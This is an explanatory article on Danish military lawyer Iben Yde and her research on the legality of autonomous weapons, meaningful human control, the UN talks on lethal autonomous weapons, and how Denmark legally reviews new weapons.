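# Iben Yde: Danish military lawyer and researcher on the law of armed conflict

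## From military legal adviser to researcher

Iben Yde is a Danish lawyer who works on the law of armed conflict and how it applies to weapons that choose their own targets. She first advised the Danish armed forces, then wrote a doctoral thesis at Aarhus University on weapons with autonomous attack functions. By 2019 she was teaching and doing research at the Royal Danish Defence College (Forsvarsakademiet). Much of her published work is in Danish and is written for officials and officers who must decide whether Denmark may buy a weapon and how its forces may use it.

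Lawyers have a large part in the governance of military AI because states have written so few rules specifically for it. In 2021 no rule of international law expressly banned or limited autonomy in weapons, as Yde noted in *Autonome våbensystemer og kunstig intelligens i danske våbenscreeninger*, a four-page memo for Danish authorities. Governments therefore had to rely on older, more general rules, and lawyers had to work out how those rules apply to machines. In *Den analoge folkeret udfordres af digital cyberkrig*, an article for a foreign-policy magazine, Schack and Yde (2019) traced the difficulty to the rules' assumption that a human being controls every weapon. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that when an autonomous weapon acts unlawfully, nobody understands or controls its decisions well enough to bear the blame, so states should negotiate binding prohibitions on unpredictable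 systems. Yde's thesis instead concluded that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, though many uses of them would be.

### The rules and the adviser

The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, is the body of international rules on how war may be fought. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. The central treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, which Denmark joined in 1982. The law also includes customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

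Some of these rules concern particular weapons. In *Autonome våbensystemer i danske våbenscreeninger*, a report on how Denmark examines new weapons, Yde (2021) counted 15 types that treaties ban or restrict, among them chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Autonomous weapons were not on the list, but the general principles still apply to them, because the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that those principles cover all weapons, including future ones. A weapon that no treaty forbids can still be used in an unlawful attack. For example, a soldier who aims a rifle at a civilian commits a crime, even though the rifle itself is legal.

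Attacks fall under the targeting rules, which are three duties.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Suppose a gun crew sees three lorries on a road at dusk. If the lorries carry ammunition to the front, the crew may fire. If they carry families out of a town, it may not, and if the crew cannot tell who is on board, it must presume that the people are civilians.
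- **Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still forbidden if the attacker must expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Schack, Yde and Kjeldgaard-Pedersen (2023), in *InterMil-opdatering nr. 4 om folkeretten og krigen i Israel/Palæstina*, recall a case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A considerable number of soldiers stood in a mixed crowd of about 200 people, several children among them. The judges indicated that anyone attacking the crowd would clearly have to expect disproportionate losses, although their remarks did not in the end decide the case.
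- **Precautions.** Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. Take a bridge that carries army supplies at all hours and commuters in the morning. An air force may be entitled to destroy it, but if a strike at three in the morning would do the job as well as one at eight, the planners have to choose three.

Each of the duties requires someone to judge facts that are often incomplete before the attack, rather than apply a fixed limit. Military legal advisers are lawyers who help commanders make that judgement by advising them on the law that governs their operations. The first Additional Protocol obliges states to make such advisers available. The decision to attack stays with the commander.

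At sea, a military legal adviser's work covers much more than war. In 2021 the Danish warship *Esbern Snare* sailed to the Gulf of Guinea to counter piracy, and a few weeks later its crew fought suspected pirates. Four people died, one was seriously wounded, and a trial followed in Denmark. The University of Copenhagen's *Breakfast Briefing with Jakob Dideriksen*, the announcement of a talk by an official who worked on the mission, lists some of the legal issues: the law of the sea, the force a crew may use when policing rather than fighting a war, and what to do with suspects once they are on board. Yde had already moved to research by then, but navies ask their lawyers questions like these.

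### The navy and the military manual

Yde has a cand.jur., the Danish master's degree in law, and later worked as a military legal adviser. The earliest publication to describe that work is Denmark's first military manual, a document that sets out how a state wants its own forces to understand and apply international law. Many states had one long before Denmark did. The political parties behind the defence agreement for 2010–2014, the multi-year deal that settles defence policy and spending, decided that Denmark should have one too, and Defence Command Denmark set up a task force in 2012.

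In his foreword to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Military Manual* (2016), the defence minister, Peter Christensen, described it as a legal framework for planning Danish participation in international operations and drafting the accompanying orders. General Peter Bartram, then Chief of Defence, named planning staffs, commanders and military legal advisers as its users, and wanted all training in international law for military operations to build on it. The editor, Jes Rynkeby Knudsen, led a core team of three legal advisers and an army major, who between them had experience from Bosnia, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the waters off the Horn of Africa.

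For chapter 14, on naval operations, Knudsen turned to Mathias Buch and Iben Yde, two military legal advisers attached to the Royal Danish Navy. In his preface, he credits them jointly with the text and describes them as having considerable international experience of the navy's operations. Naval operations need their own chapter because a warship may have to obey several bodies of law on one voyage. The law of the sea determines where it may sail and which vessels its crew may stop. Human rights law protects the people the crew detains, and the law of armed conflict also applies if the ship takes part in a war. Other chapters cover rules that the navy shares with the army and the air force. Chapter 8 deals with military objectives and civilian harm, and chapter 9 with weapons, including those for use at sea.

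The manual was the first official handbook on the law of war for Danish officers. It contains almost nothing on autonomous weapons, although Yde, who helped write it, had been studying them for a doctorate. Five years later she pointed out that the glossary defines them but the manual does not discuss them in the weapons chapter or anywhere else, and that the definition differs considerably from those international lawyers normally use.

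### The doctorate and its subject

The thesis is titled *The Legal Implications of Weapons Systems with Autonomous Attack Capabilities*. Three lawyers assessed it: William Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Frederik Harhoff of the University of Southern Denmark and Jens Vedsted-Hansen of Aarhus. Boothby had also advised the team behind the military manual. Yde's bibliography dates the thesis to 2016, and Aarhus University called it "recently defended" in a news item of 17 January 2017, so the defence took place in 2016 or in the first days of 2017.

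Yde was employed by Defence Command Denmark when Aarhus University published *Researcher: War robots are not illegal*, so the item carries a note that her comments rest solely on her research at the university. For years afterwards, she continued to comment as a scholar on the legal limits of weapons while working inside the defence establishment that might buy them.

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. This definition is close to the one in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, and Yde draws two conclusions from it. First, only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets counts. A drone that flies itself across a border but waits for a person to pick the target is not an autonomous weapon in the legal debate. Second, only human involvement after activation counts. A weapon that finds and strikes a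 target alone is autonomous even though people wrote its software and switched it on. No weapon is therefore autonomous in every respect, which may be why some writers prefer to speak of weapons with autonomous functions. Yde's thesis title uses similar wording.

Lawyers and engineers often classify weapons by the human operator's role in the "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. If the operator is in the loop, the weapon cannot fire without their approval. If the operator is on the loop, the weapon can do everything itself, but the operator watches it and can interrupt it. If the operator is out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

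That scheme doesn't specify how complicated the machine's own decision process is, which varies enormously. A landmine has only one response, which is to explode when something heavy enough presses on it. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, chooses among several responses by fixed if-then rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. A more complex system would receive a goal, such as control of the air over a certain area, and find its own way of reaching it. A NATO study that Yde discusses treats this last kind as different from mere automation because it involves real decisions. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey disagrees and calls autonomy an advanced form of automation. Yde agrees with Sharkey to the extent of placing all these systems on one scale, with no sharp line where automation ends.

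In 2021 Denmark had no official definition of autonomous weapons, and Yde declined to offer a precise technical one. Yde's report did not need one, as a treaty banning such weapons would, because a state has to examine the legality of every new weapon it acquires, however engineers classify it.

### The Defence College and InterMil

By 2019 Yde was an *adjunkt*, roughly an assistant professor, at the Royal Danish Defence College. According to the author note to her article with Marc Schack, a fellow lawyer at the college, she was a former military legal adviser at Defence Command, and her field was the international law of military technology and military operations. Her special interests listed there were attack functions (the parts of a weapons system that find a target and strike it), targeting law (the three duties in attack and how forces carry them out), and maritime operations (the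 subject of her chapter with Buch).

Yde and K. Nørgaard wrote about the legal perspective for a 2018 Danish book on military robots. In 2021 she edited *Smart krig* ("Smart war"), a volume on military uses of AI, with T. Galasz Nielsen and R. Dahlberg. According to the note in her 2021 report, she worked at the college's Institute for Military Technology and also headed its centre for operational international law (Center for Operativ Folkeret).

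Much of Yde's later work came out through InterMil (International Law & Military Operations), a University of Copenhagen research project run with the Defence College. The project advises Danish authorities on these subjects. It began in 2019, when the law faculty made an agreement with the university's Centre for Military Studies. The parties to the 2018–2023 defence agreement had asked for more attention to the legal problems of international operations, cyber, drones and electronic warfare. According to the University of Copenhagen's *International Law & Military Operations (InterMil)*, the agreement brought 1.8 million kroner a year for five years.

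Yde was a named contact for two of the project's themes, new military technology (with Astrid Kjeldgaard-Pedersen) and military operations at sea (with Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen). Within these themes she published the 2021 report and two papers in 2023, one on uncrewed maritime systems and the other on electronic warfare. She wrote the electronic warfare paper with Ulrik Graff, who had been one of the legal advisers on the core team of the military manual.

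The parties that fund this research through the defence agreement are also among those it advises, as is the Ministry of Defence, and Yde worked at the armed forces' own college, which may raise doubts about the research's independence. The editors' foreword to Yde's report states that the University of Copenhagen's guidelines on freedom of research and on keeping clients at arm's length cover the centre and its partners, that the analyses do not express the views of the government or the armed forces, and that outside scholars review each study in the series before publication. The report's criticism of its client is a better sign of independence than these rules, which cannot show that an author felt free. It warns that Denmark's habit of assembling a new team for each weapons review makes it hard to retain expertise.

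Yde still had the rank of *adjunkt* and a Defence College address on 24 November 2023, when InterMil issued her commentary with Schack and Kjeldgaard-Pedersen. The project has continued, with about two million kroner a year from the defence budget. Schack, Graff and Kjeldgaard-Pedersen (2025), in *International Law & Military Operations (InterMil)*, list five researchers, not including Yde. Her absence alone tells us little, because the list also omits Graff.

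By the spring of 2025, Yde had a post outside the college. The 10 April podcast episode *Just War feat. Iben Yde and Claus Borg Reinholdt* (With, 2025) introduces her as a lawyer and consultant at Rethink Advisory. In it, she describes her work as a military lawyer and adviser and discusses human control of weapons and the UN talks on regulating them.

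## Whether autonomous weapons are unlawful, and what human control requires

Yde's doctoral thesis, subtitled *Towards an Understanding of the Changes in Human Influence on Target Selection and Engagement*, concluded that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, but that armed forces had to keep them under human control, at least with the technology of the time. These conclusions are compatible because the law judges a weapon separately from an attack made with it. Aarhus University's examples of what the thesis covers are missile defence systems, sophisticated ammunition, and the combat drones, submersibles and tanks of the future. A conclusion about one of these weapons may not apply to another.

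### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

If a weapon is unlawful by nature, no soldier may use it against anyone, however carefully, but armed forces may keep a weapon when only a particular use of it is unlawful, as with the rifle aimed at a civilian.

Apart from the treaties on particular weapons, two general principles can make a weapon unlawful by nature. The first forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm to soldiers than is needed to put them out of action. An example is a shell that fills the body with splinters X-rays cannot detect. The second forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons, which either cannot be aimed at a military target or, like a contagious disease, have effects that cannot be contained.

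Autonomy makes no difference to the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer chose when to fire. The rule against indiscriminate weapons is harder to satisfy, since a machine that picked its targets at random would break it anywhere. But a system that can recognise only missiles can still be used where it will encounter nothing else. Autonomous weapons as a class therefore comply with both rules, though a badly built one may not.

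States have made the same distinction in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the UN forum where they discuss these weapons. One paragraph of the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft, prohibits in all circumstances the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the law for some other reason. The next paragraph prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances, so the same weapon might be lawful to use in a desert but not in a suburb.

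### The argument of the thesis

Yde's reasoning, as Aarhus University reported it, runs as follows.

1. No existing rule bans autonomous weapons as such.
2. The targeting rules still bind every attack.
3. The technology of the time could not meet those rules in a number of situations.
4. So autonomous weapons had to remain under human control.

The claim that no rule bans these weapons still appears correct. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the prohibitions and restrictions it wants as "additional and complementary" to existing law, which suggests that the ICRC does not think the law already contains them.

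The targeting rules apply to every attack because they are addressed to people and states. The GGE on LAWS draft says that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and none on machines. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore make sure that the attack will comply with the rules, and cannot defend a violation by saying that the machine decided.

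The claim about technology, by contrast, is a factual judgement from about 2016, and it concerns only some situations. Yde thought land was especially difficult because the surroundings are far more complex than in the air or under water, and the risk of accidents is much greater.

The conclusion has the same limit. Yde said that autonomous weapons were "currently" required to be under human control. On this argument, human control is a means of obeying the targeting rules, and people must supply whatever judgement the machine lacks. They would have to supply less if the machine were better or the setting easier. Many of Yde's opponents want a requirement for human control that would not be reduced in either case.

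### The case for a ban

The best-known opponents are Human Rights Watch, whose campaign against "killer robots" drew wide attention to the subject in 2013, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars. Both held that autonomous weapons were already illegal, partly because the law requires people to control the choice of targets. They also considered it immoral to let a machine decide to kill. Schack and Yde noted in 2019 that other critics also say such weapons make it hard to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong.

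The argument about human choice is strongest for proportionality. The law requires an attacker to weigh a destroyed radar against a dead child, even though there is no common measure for the two. It seems to rely on the judgement of someone who understands what a death is and will have to answer for the decision. If an autonomous weapon by definition excludes that kind of judgement, better sensors will not make it lawful.

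The dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The person dies because a sensor reading matched a profile. Nobody considered that person, so nobody could hesitate or show mercy.

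War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so if an autonomous drone kills a family on a farm, a prosecutor may find nobody to charge. The programmers may have written its software years earlier without ever having heard of the farm, and the commander may have launched it after good test results with no reason to expect the attack. The state may still owe compensation.

Yde accepted that there are "a number of valid moral and political arguments" against autonomous weapons, but argued that these are not legal prohibitions and that the public debate had mixed up law, politics and ethics. She said people should instead discuss when, and within what limits, using the weapons is acceptable.

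This reply is hard to rebut if the dignity argument is a claim about existing law, which has long let gunners shell soldiers they will never see. Campaigners have one way to turn the moral objection into a legal one, the Martens clause, which the GGE on LAWS draft repeats. Where no treaty applies, the clause protects civilians and combatants under principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. But if it were enough to outlaw a weapon that many people find repugnant, states would have had less need for separate treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

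The reply is less complete on the claim about human choice, which is a legal one. Yde's side can argue that a person who decides where, when and against what to activate a weapon has also made a judgement. Whether that judgement covers the eventual attack depends on how much can change between activation and the attack.

Responsibility is even harder to settle. The draft says that it "cannot be transferred to machines", which is a sound principle but does not establish whom a prosecutor should charge. The ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects helps more, because it puts a commander at fault for launching a drone without being able to tell what it would do. It does not settle who is responsible for failures nobody could have foreseen. Ordinary missiles go astray too, and nobody has to be legally to blame for every accident, but that would be much harder to accept if such accidents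 became routine.

### A ship at sea and a drone over a town

On Yde's reasoning, the crew of a warship on the open sea may let a missile-defence gun such as Phalanx fire without approving each shot. The ICRC counts missiles, like tanks and warships, as military objectives by nature. It sees a significantly lower risk of hitting something protected when an autonomous weapon attacks such objects than when the target is military only because of its present use, such as a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. There are also few bystanders at sea, and the crew can take precautions beforehand by watching the air traffic and keeping the gun off while an airliner is near. Once a missile appears, a person who had to approve each shot might well be too slow.

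Most of the arguments against autonomous weapons have little force here. The gun shoots at an object with nobody in it, so it offends no one's dignity, and the captain who ordered it switched on is an obvious person to hold responsible. Only the claim that a human must select every target counts against the gun, and taken literally, that claim would forbid a defence that navies have relied on for decades.

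A drone might be sent into a town to find and kill enemy fighters, many of whom wear no uniform. A man with something long on his shoulder may be carrying a rocket launcher or a drainpipe. A fighter who was a lawful target a minute earlier may since have been wounded or surrendered. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law, and it mentions wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Proportionality is also hard to judge, because the value of killing one fighter depends on the rest of the battle, about which the drone may have very little information. With the technology Yde examined, the attack would be illegal unless a person controlled it.

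Yde and the campaigners thus agree about the town, but for different reasons. If tests one day showed drones making fewer unlawful attacks than trained soldiers, in towns as well as on ranges, Yde's argument would no longer rule out the drone, while the dignity objection would be as strong as before. A ban meant to survive such progress needs new law, which campaigners now ask for. In September 2026 Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to start negotiating a treaty and said its prohibitions should extend to autonomous weapons that target people, a ban that would not cover the ship's gun.

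### From legality to human control

By 2019 the debate over autonomous weapons had begun to change. Schack and Yde compared it with the earlier debate about armed drones, which began after American Predators went into action over Afghanistan in 2001. At first many people asked whether drone warfare was lawful at all. Eighteen years later, people broadly agreed that a drone is a weapons system like any other, and lawyers had turned to narrower problems, such as how a small country with limited resources should verify its targets.

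Schack and Yde saw general agreement only that anyone who uses autonomous weapons must arrange the operation so that people keep the necessary degree of control. This agreement had to some extent shifted attention from rather fruitless quarrels over whether the weapons are "lawful or unlawful" to what makes control "effective" or "meaningful". States had not agreed on what those terms mean, or even on how to define the weapons. Schack and Yde attributed this mainly to the technology's growing complexity and to a general lack of understanding of the conditions in which forces use it.

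They expected the problem to get worse. The automated weapons of 2019 were fairly predictable, but the next generation would be so complicated that hardly anyone could find out how a system had reached a particular result, such as classifying a person on the battlefield as a civilian or as a combatant who may be attacked. An operator would find it extremely difficult to supervise such a system and step in before it made a mistake.

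An operator with a stop button can use it well only if she notices that an attack is coming, recognises that the target is wrong, and presses in time. With a gun like Phalanx, she can often tell when a situation falls outside its rules. An opaque system gives her a label, "combatant", without the grounds for it, so she can check the label only by identifying the person again herself. The button gives her hardly any control unless she has the time and images to do that, in which case the machine has saved her little work.

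This suggests that people should exercise much of their control before the weapon is launched, and the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 goes some way in that direction. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to secure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human being assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may make on its own;
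- a bar on significant changes to the mission by the system itself, including through learning while in use;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself.

Limits on area and time work even if nobody understands how the machine works, so they suit the ship well. They help much less in the town, where even a smaller area would contain both fighters and civilians.

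In the draft, as in the thesis, human control is a means of ensuring that the weapons comply with international law, which leaves governments room to read it narrowly. A few hours before the expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, the Turkish delegate said that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use, according to a UN transcript. Russia thinks that each state should choose its own forms of control.

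### Early decisions and the UN talks

Yde wanted politicians to consider early whether new rules were needed. She argued that regulation would become harder the longer they waited, because financial and political interests in these weapons would grow. She meant the interests of the arms industry and of armed forces that hoped to keep soldiers out of danger and save on personnel. Two years later, she and Schack wrote that new regulation was not imminent because states showed little willingness to compromise.

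The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, 42 states called the resulting draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

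The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after US and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, they removed requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. They also removed references to explainability and traceability, which bear directly on the difficulties of supervision and responsibility. The report kept the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot operate within the law.

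It also contains a working definition, which the US delegation praised as something that had "long eluded" the group. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its makers intended. A weapon falls under the definition if people give it a class of targets and leave it to find the members, but not if they send it against a particular enemy formation, because they have then chosen the targets themselves. The drone over the town and the ship's gun both clearly fall under the definition.

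Governments judged the outcome very differently a week later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said the result was well below its expectations but wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia held that existing law already applies in full, so it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Yde had taken much the same view of existing law but concluded that politicians should consider whether it needed additions.

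Early in the week of the November review conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. Decisions require consensus, however. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the standpoint of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument, but they have not settled whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament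 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Almost ten years after Yde's warning, no binding rules deal specifically with autonomous weapons, and the states that resist such rules include leading developers of the technology. Turkey and India both asked that the work leave research and development alone, which is the sort of interest she described. It is less clear that delay created the resistance, since Russia called its own position "unchanged" and support for a treaty grew during the same years. The consensus rule may explain the lack of binding rules as much as the passage of time does, because it allows one government to block all the others.

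### Autonomy on the battlefield

In January 2017 Aarhus University reported that Israel, the United States and Russia were using increasingly autonomous weapons, but still by remote control or under human supervision. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality". Activists cited by ABC News in November said that the most worrying type, armed drones able to strike targets independently, had appeared in a few instances in conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out.

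AI that proposes targets to people seems to have spread faster. The US military used a chatbot made by the company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to *Washington Post* reporting relayed by IANS. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon in Yde's sense as long as people decide on each attack. But the operator still has to judge a result that a machine produced for reasons they may not be able to see. A thousand targets a day is about one every minute and a half. That rate doesn't show whether people examined each target properly, since a large staff could have done so by working in parallel.

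The human review that American and Russian diplomats removed from the Geneva text would have applied to this practice. US forces do have their own rule, a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

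## How a state should review autonomous weapons before acquiring them

An operator with a minute to check a target has to rely on what someone established about the weapon long before. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Unlike most of the protocol, Article 36 also applies in peacetime, when states often buy their weapons. In 2021 Yde called such reviews probably the most important safeguard against unlawful autonomous weapons as long as no specific rules exist.

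The negotiators who drafted the protocol in Geneva also considered an international body to monitor new weapons, and some doubted the rules would work without one. They could not agree on it, so they compromised on Article 36, under which each state reviews its own weapons and no outsider can interfere with its purchases.

Denmark became the 19th state to accept the duty when it joined the protocol in 1982, but it set formal rules for its reviews only in 2018. In 2001 the defence ministry told the Danish Red Cross that it had no formal procedure and that the army, navy and air force dealt with the matter as part of their purchasing.

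### The Danish procedure

A circular of May 2018 gives the task of legal review to the defence ministry's acquisition agency, FMI. Yde thought this made sense, because a legal review has little influence on a purchase unless it is part of the purchasing process. FMI puts together a team for each case, whereas some other states use standing committees. FMI can also require other authorities to help. For example, Defence Command's lawyers advise on the law, and the forces' medical service advises on wounds.

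The review must take place as early as possible. A state that develops a weapon may have to repeat it as the design changes, while one that buys a finished product must complete it before deciding to buy. The review covers more than the part that explodes. For an artillery piece, it includes the sensors and the fire-control system. Software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm also needs a review, as a "means of warfare", even if it is not built into a weapon. Denmark would therefore have to review software of the kind that helped US forces choose targets in Iran.

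FMI sorts weapons into two levels. Level 1 covers firearms, launchers and platforms such as ships and aircraft, together with weapons designed only for use against equipment. Officials normally review these on paper at an annual meeting. Level 2 covers weapons designed to act directly on people. FMI plans a fuller review of these alongside the purchase, with tests and outside experts where necessary. The level depends on what the weapon hits, regardless of whether a person or a machine chooses the target. An autonomous drone built to destroy radars could therefore get only the paper review, unless officials noticed a problem and moved it to Level 2.

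Reviewers work from a technical description of the weapon's purpose, normal intended use, reliability, effect on the target and risks. They do not have to consider every way a soldier might misuse it. Yde noticed that FMI's template has no heading for risks, although the circular requires reviewers to document them. Ethics is not a formal part of the review. The military manual does not mention the Martens clause when it discusses weapons, so Yde inferred that Denmark gives the clause no separate weight in reviews.

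Reviewers can find a weapon lawful, unlawful or lawful on conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns. FMI enters any conditions in the forces' management system, where the units that use the weapon can read them. The circular does not specify what happens after a negative result, but Yde reads it as barring the purchase. That would make Danish reviews stricter than those of Germany, Belgium and Norway, where an official such as a minister or chief of defence can overrule the review. The results are confidential.

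### What autonomy changes

Deciding what counts as part of the weapon is easy for a rifle but much harder for a system that compares its own camera pictures with satellite images, radar data and a target database. Yde would include any component that the weapon needs to work as intended. Communications equipment and software that only improve an attack may need their own review, but she would test them together with the weapon, because separate tests do not show how the whole system performs.

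The operator is arguably part of that whole. Yde argues against leaving operators to their instructors, because nobody guarantees that the training covers the law. A clumsy operator does not make a weapon unlawful, but a review could still test, for example, whether one person can supervise several drones at once and step in when one goes wrong.

Software also makes it hard to tell when a review is finished. An approved weapon counts as new if a modification could affect the purpose it was designed for, and lawyers look mainly for changes in how it performs in combat. Repainting a bomb doesn't make it new, but adding a kit that turns it from unguided to GPS-guided does. Yde thinks a substantial change of use also makes a weapon new, for example if the navy bought an armed drone for use at sea and the forces now want to fly it over land.

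A weapon that learns in service may change in this way without anyone deciding that it should, and the change may be hard to notice because engineers cannot easily inspect an opaque system. Yde proposed monitoring such weapons continuously or, where that is impossible, testing them at fixed intervals, though a weapon could still change between tests. In 2021, researchers were still developing systems that would report their own learning to an operator.

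With older weapons, reviewers could mostly leave compliance with the targeting rules to the people using them. Yde argued that when a weapon takes over a task governed by those rules, the review must examine whether it can perform the task lawfully. If it is designed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, someone has to test whether it can. The same applies to software that only informs a human decision, because an officer who relies on a faulty estimate will judge wrongly.

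Precautions are harder to review in advance because they depend on the particular attack, and Yde left most of them to the people who plan it. But reviewers can check whether an operator would be able to call off an attack if the target turned out to be unlawful, since a stop command sent over a data link won't reach a weapon that has flown out of contact. They can also examine how much certainty is required before the weapon attacks, and how many sources must confirm the target.

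All this depends on testing, which Yde considered perhaps the greatest difficulty. The lawyer Netta Goussac had objected that nobody can review a weapon whose behaviour on the battlefield is uncertain. Yde replied that a state can still review an opaque weapon if tests show enough about how it behaves. This seems right in principle, but it means that unreliable tests would make the legal conclusion unreliable too.

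Yde gave no general number of tests and doubted that anyone could. Elementary statistics gives an idea of the scale. If a weapon makes no mistake in *n* independent trials, the upper limit *p* on its error rate, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 perfect trials, a reviewer can be confident only that the weapon makes fewer than about one mistake in every hundred attacks. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 perfect trials, and even then the figure holds only for conditions like those of the test. Computer simulation makes so many trials practical, but Yde expected that it might need to be supplemented with real-world trials.

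The law sets no permissible error rate. Yde suggested comparing a new weapon with the one it would replace, and holding it to a higher standard if it targets people or operates unsupervised. Only some errors matter legally, such as mistaking a bus for a tank, which may kill the passengers. Overlooking a tank just makes the weapon less useful. She also thought a military advantage, such as sparing a force's own soldiers, might justify accepting lower reliability. That is more debatable, because the soldiers would be safer while civilians near the target might suffer from the extra errors.

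### The checklist applied to an invented weapon

Yde turned these points into seven questions. In the following illustration, the weapon and the test results are invented. Denmark is considering a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it with an explosive charge. This one looks for mobile air-defence radars. Ten seconds before diving, it sends the operator a picture, and the operator can stop it.

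1. Does a treaty ban or restrict this particular kind of weapon? No.
2. Can its users direct it at specific military targets in normal use? Yes, wherever it can tell a radar from other vehicles.
3. Would the charge cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment? No, it is an ordinary explosive charge.
4. If the weapon selects targets itself, can it comply with the targeting rules reliably enough? In 300 trials over open heath it never picks a wrong vehicle. Beside a harbour it takes 12 of 200 mobile cranes for radars. It cannot tell how many people are standing next to a vehicle.
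5. Does it allow as much human control as it needs, with a usable screen and an effective way to stop it? An operator who watches one munition stops nearly every mistaken dive. An operator who watches four misses a third of them. If the link fails, the munition attacks anyway.
6. Do operational risks or weaknesses threaten its lawful use? An enemy can jam the link, and false navigation signals can lead the munition out of its area.
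7. Is it clear who is responsible for what? Nobody has written down who approves changes to the recognition software.

The munition would probably be lawful under certain conditions. The forces could use it only over open country where they had good reason to expect no civilians, with one operator for each munition. The supplier would have to make it break off when it lost the link or left its area, and FMI would have to name the person who approves updates. If the supplier later retrained the software to recognise more kinds of vehicle, the munition would need at least a supplementary review.

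But the munition is meant for equipment, so FMI could place it in level 1. In that case the cranes might never come up at the annual meeting.

### The recommendations and their cost

Yde recommended a separate procedure for every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, however simple its workings. It could take the form of a third level, and should also cover AI software that selects targets or estimates civilian harm for attacks. Reviewers would then not have to argue about which weapons are truly autonomous, and would know from the start that a case needed technical experts and a test plan. She also recommended that Denmark

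- reconsider how it organises reviews, perhaps replacing the changing teams with a standing committee of trained members;
- gradually build up the forces' own expertise in testing;
- coordinate its tests with those of the defence industry;
- work with other states on test procedures, and join bodies such as NATO's Science and Technology Organisation.

Yde did not think all of this was urgent, because several of the problems would emerge only over years or decades, but she advised starting early on organisation and training. That timetable may have been too relaxed. By March 2025, *Militær AI* (Jacobsen, 2025) cited several reports of drones that used AI to find and attack targets by themselves in Ukraine, Gaza, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, although it was unclear how much control people had kept.

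A small state will struggle most with the testing. Yde expected that very few states could afford the facilities. Manufacturers know their products best and test them anyway, so sharing their tests saves money. This requires politicians to find a way for companies and agencies to exchange classified information. But manufacturers also want to sell their products, and Yde noted that their product descriptions may not cover every weakness. A state that can afford fewer tests has to rely more on those descriptions in its review.

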